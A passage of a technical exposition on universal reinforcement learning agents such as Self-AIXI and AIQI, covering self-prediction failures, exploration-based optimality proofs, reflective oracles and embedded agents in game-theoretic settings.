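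It fails in simple cases. Suppose an agent knows its environment completely and discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$. At home it can stay, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or leave, for no reward. After leaving, it has to turn left, for a reward of 0 per step forever, or right, for a reward of 1 per step forever. Leaving and turning right is worth 0.9, and staying forever is worth 0.5.

The agent's self-model contains two policies. A settled policy, with weight 0.9, always stays at home but would turn right if it reached the turning. A restless policy, with weight 0.1, leaves half the time and then turns right one time in ten.

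Leaving would refute the settled policy and move all the weight to the restless one, so leaving looks worth only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against about 0.48 for staying. The agent therefore stays, which makes it more confident that it follows the settled policy. If it were placed at the turning, it would turn right, since 1 is better than 0. Its actual policy is therefore the settled one. The self-model includes this policy and soon predicts the agent's actions almost perfectly, yet the agent earns 0.5 forever. AIXI, with the same knowledge of the environment, would plan both steps and leave.

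The uncorrected formula instead keeps the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 after the agent leaves, so it values leaving at about 0.82. Wyeth and colleagues describe an agent that uses this formula as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, which considers only what an action causes. The corrected agent is an evidential decision theorist, which also considers what the action would reveal.

The off-policy condition would exclude the example. It limits how far the predicted behaviour can fall short of the optimum after the worst next action. That expected shortfall must be less than $1/\gamma$, or about 1.11, times the expected shortfall after the actions the agent expects to take. In the example, the shortfall is 0.9 at the turning and about 0.4 at home, a ratio of about 2.25.

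Planning a few more steps ahead does not solve the problem by itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that maximise over the next $k$ actions and use self-prediction for the rest. Once the self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, an agent that plans $k$ steps before relying on it should in effect plan $2k$ steps ahead, and repeating this process should extend the horizon without limit. The paper shows that these agents converge to full planning for any $k$, but only under additional assumptions about the mixture.

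In the example, an agent that plans two steps would leave home. But suppose that reaching the reward takes two right turns in a row, so that the best plan is worth 0.81. The two-step planner can choose to leave and to make the first turn, but it has to predict the second, which the restless policy makes one time in ten. It therefore values leaving at 0.081 and stays. For any fixed $k$, a similar corridor keeps a $k$-step planner at home if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The self-model learns from the histories that occur, and in those the agent never plans at the turns.

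### Predicting returns instead of percepts

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment either. For each action, it predicts its own return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors, rules that give a probability to each possible return after a history and an action. AIQI rounds each return down to a multiple of $1/M$ to keep the number of possible returns finite. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the return-predictors that have predicted returns well, as AIXI does with environments. The returns already reflect the agent's later behaviour, so AIQI needs no separate self-model.

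An agent receives each percept immediately, but it learns a 66-step return only 66 steps after choosing the action. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its history at regular intervals. With a horizon of $H = 66$ and a period of $N = 104$, it uses 104 separate mixtures of return-predictors in turn. At step 1,000, it uses the mixture whose input is the full history with returns inserted at steps 64, 168, 272 and so on up to 896. The return at step 896 depends on rewards up to step 961, all of which the agent has received.

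A period of 66 would be long enough for each prediction. The other 38 steps are for the proof, which uses the predictions AIQI would make at imagined future histories. At step $t$, the mixture for step $t + 38$ needs a return from step $t - 66$, and the last reward in that return arrived at step $t - 1$. The proof can therefore use predictions for 38 steps ahead without needing a return that the agent doesn't know yet.

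### From one good step to full optimality

For an agent with policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, let the one-step gap be what it could gain by choosing the best next action and then behaving as usual. The full gap is its shortfall from the optimal value:

$$\delta_1(h) = \max_a Q_\nu^\pi(h,a) - V_\nu^\pi(h), \qquad \delta_\infty(h) = V_\nu^*(h) - V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

AIQI's predictions become accurate, so it nearly always picks the best next action, given how it will behave later. This makes the one-step gap small. Kim and Lee link the two gaps with the inequality

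$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t}) \le \delta_1(h_{<t}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(h_{1:t})\big]$$

The agent can fall short of optimal behaviour because its next action is wrong or because its later behaviour is. The loss from later behaviour starts one step later, so it counts only $\gamma$ times as much. The expectation is taken after the action for which optimal later behaviour would improve most on the agent's own.

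Applying the inequality to its own right-hand side $L$ times gives

$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t}) \le \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_1(h_{<t+l})\big]$$

The first term shrinks as $L$ grows, leaving only one-step gaps. But these gaps lie along a path that the agent may almost never take. In the example with the turning, that path leads out of the house, where the self-model is wrong. AIQI's random actions solve this problem. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions to choose from, it takes any particular series of $L$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^L$. If its predictions become accurate enough over the future as a whole, they must also be accurate along every such path.

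The theorem says that AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with probability 1, in every environment for which its return-predictors include the true one. This is strong asymptotic optimality with a permitted loss. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the conditions work out as follows:

| Setting | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 |
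| Number of return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| Horizon $H$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the discount weight lies beyond it | 66 steps |
| Period $N$ | at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 steps |

The proof divides the permitted loss of 0.1 into five parts of 0.02, one each for rewards beyond the 39 steps of the chain, prediction errors, the rounding of returns, rewards beyond the horizon, and random actions.

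The theorem doesn't bound how long AIQI takes to reach this level, and the proof suggests a very long time. With two actions, each series of 39 actions may have a probability of only about $10^{-129}$. To control what happens after every such series, the proof requires the overall prediction error to be even smaller than that.

AIQI also never stops taking risks. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, it takes the action it considers worse about once in 2,000 steps. If that action is fatal, AIQI has less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. It is still nearly optimal by the theorem's standard, because a risk of 1 in 2,000 per step hardly lowers its value while it survives, and past losses don't count.

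The result extends to other discount functions only if their weights fall at least as fast as those of some geometric discount, which keeps the horizon bounded. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI's value in the mixture $\xi$ eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value.

### Learning from another agent's history

Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not self-optimising. It can fail when given a history that another policy produced, even if a good policy for that history exists. This is because it learns from the returns that followed each action, and those returns depended on what the other policy did next.

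Kim and Lee prove this with an environment made of short episodes. In a two-step version with $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent receives a reward only at the end of each episode. It gets 1 if it plays A twice, 0 if it plays A and then something else, and 0.2 if it starts with anything but A. The policy that produces the history plays A again after a first A only 10% of the time.

On this history, the average reward has been 0.1 after starting with A and 0.2 after starting with another action. AIQI learns both figures correctly and avoids A. An agent with a model of the environment would predict that playing A twice earns 1 every time. At the start of each episode, AIQI's value is at least 0.175 below the optimum, and more data from the same policy doesn't help.

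AIQI avoids this problem when it produces its own history, because the returns then come from its own continuations. If it began to play the second A reliably, its estimate for the first A would rise.

### Repairing Self-AIXI

The same chain of inequalities works for Self-AIXI if the agent also acts at random with a fixed probability $\tau$. Kim and Lee first show that the two mixtures together predict the true future of the agent and its environment ever more accurately. Random actions extend this accuracy to paths the agent seldom takes. The rest of the proof then carries over and no longer requires the off-policy condition.

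In the example with the turning, suppose the agent acts at random 0.1% of the time, and so does the "settled" policy in its self-model. Each step at home halves the odds of the restless policy. After seven such steps, leaving home is more likely to be a random move by a settled agent than a choice by a restless one. The agent then predicts that it would probably turn right, so it values leaving at about 0.52, slightly more than staying forever, and its own rule no longer supports staying forever.

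Self-AIXI doesn't round its returns or cut them off at a horizon, so only the random actions cause a lasting loss. By the same argument, this loss is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, so a rate of $\tau = 0.005$ keeps it within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. The repaired agent has to explore forever, but it comes close to the optimum in the true environment. This is more than Catt and colleagues aimed for, since AIXI itself can fail to do so.

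### A model that contains its owner

These theorems still require a grain of truth. Self-AIXI's policy class must include its own policy, and one of AIQI's return-predictors must give the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. But each agent's behaviour depends on everything in its class, including the hypothesis about itself.

Adding the missing policy to the class does not help, because the larger class gives a different mixture, under which the agent may follow another policy that is also missing. The agent cannot simulate itself either, because a program that predicts itself by running itself never finishes. The same circularity arises when two agents try to predict each other.

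Some small classes of policies do contain their own best policies. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until some chosen step or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to follow one of these policies does best to follow one too. But such a class is far too narrow for a universal agent.

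Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, make large classes possible. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program give this output with probability above $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

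This freedom prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, the program's output would make that answer wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

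An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. If two actions have values 0.7 and 0.5, the agent describes a program that outputs the first action with probability $\tfrac12(0.7 - 0.5 + 1) = 0.6$, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may pick either action. The agent therefore doesn't have to recognise ties, and having to recognise them was one of the obstacles to computing AIXI. The oracle also fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never produce an output.

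Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class of all policies computable with a reflective oracle contains Self-AIXI for that class. Kim and Lee obtain a grain of truth for AIQI in the same way. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, as is the $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI.

The construction also explains how agents that maximise expected reward can end up acting at random. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other if they differ, so a player whose choice is predictable loses. Wyeth and colleagues show that Bayesian players who know the game and share an oracle eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing policy alone. If the players care mainly about the current round, each then chooses both sides about equally often. Choosing at random is rational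 only if the two sides have exactly equal values, and the oracle can make those values equal.

All players have to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people but more reasonable for a single agent modelling itself and its environment. A grain of truth is also not enough by itself. The settled agent never left home, even though its self-model gave its true policy a weight of 0.9.

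### When the agent is part of the environment

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its percepts change only the weights of environments. If the world contains a copy of the agent, this separation discards evidence, because the agent's own actions show what the copy is likely to do.

An agent can instead plan with a single universal mixture that predicts actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, joint AIXI, in a 2025 paper on embeddedness failures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* summarises their finding that the mixture covers only sequences whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which excludes joint AIXI's own behaviour. The agent therefore has no grain of truth about itself, and it fails to learn from certain incomputable sequences of actions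 and percepts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses one mixture, but over a larger class of hypotheses called universes, which assign probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To include universes that contain the agent itself, the paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new construction, a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can query.

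A preference for simple universes makes the agent expect to meet others like itself. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rules of a two-player game take 200. A universe with an unrelated opponent whose program is equally long takes about 2,200 bits to describe, while one where the opponent is a copy of the agent takes only slightly more than 1,200. The paper proves that under a simplicity prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

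This information can change what the agent does. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes the opponent's choice as fixed expects 1 more from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Suppose instead that the agent cares only about the current round and believes the opponent is an exact copy with probability $c$ and otherwise always defects. If it treats its choice as evidence about the copy's choice, it expects $2c$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if $c$ is above one half.

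Causal and evidential decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is rational. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favours the evidential view, partly because that view allows new ways to cooperate and partly because it fits current AI models that predict actions and observations together. On the causal view, cooperating is still a mistake, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's.

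### Equilibrium as a criterion

The usual definition of optimality compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment. This works if the environment stays the same when the agent's policy changes. But an embedded agent's universe includes its policy, which depends on its prior and how it plans. If the environment contains copies of the agent, a different agent would also face different opponents. We can't say how much better another policy would have done without first deciding whether the copies would have changed with it.

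The paper therefore judges agents by whether their policies form an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given the true similarities between the agents. This requires an agreed way of working out what would happen if an agent acted differently. A subjective embedded equilibrium requires only that each policy be a best response according to that agent's own beliefs about the universe, including how similar the other agents are to it.

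In repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, but they reach approximate embedded equilibria only under additional conditions. In more general environments, where agents may not see each other's actions or know how rewards arise, the paper proves that they converge to a weaker, correlated form of the subjective equilibrium.

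The subjective version can preserve the kind of error that kept a Bayesian agent away from a good slot machine. Suppose two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round, and both start with $c = 0.3$. They expect 0.6 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both defect. When both defect, a copy looks the same as an opponent that always defects, so $c$ stays at 0.3. Both players predict every round correctly and act optimally given their beliefs, but they get 1 per round forever. If either tried cooperating, the other would do the same and both would get 2.
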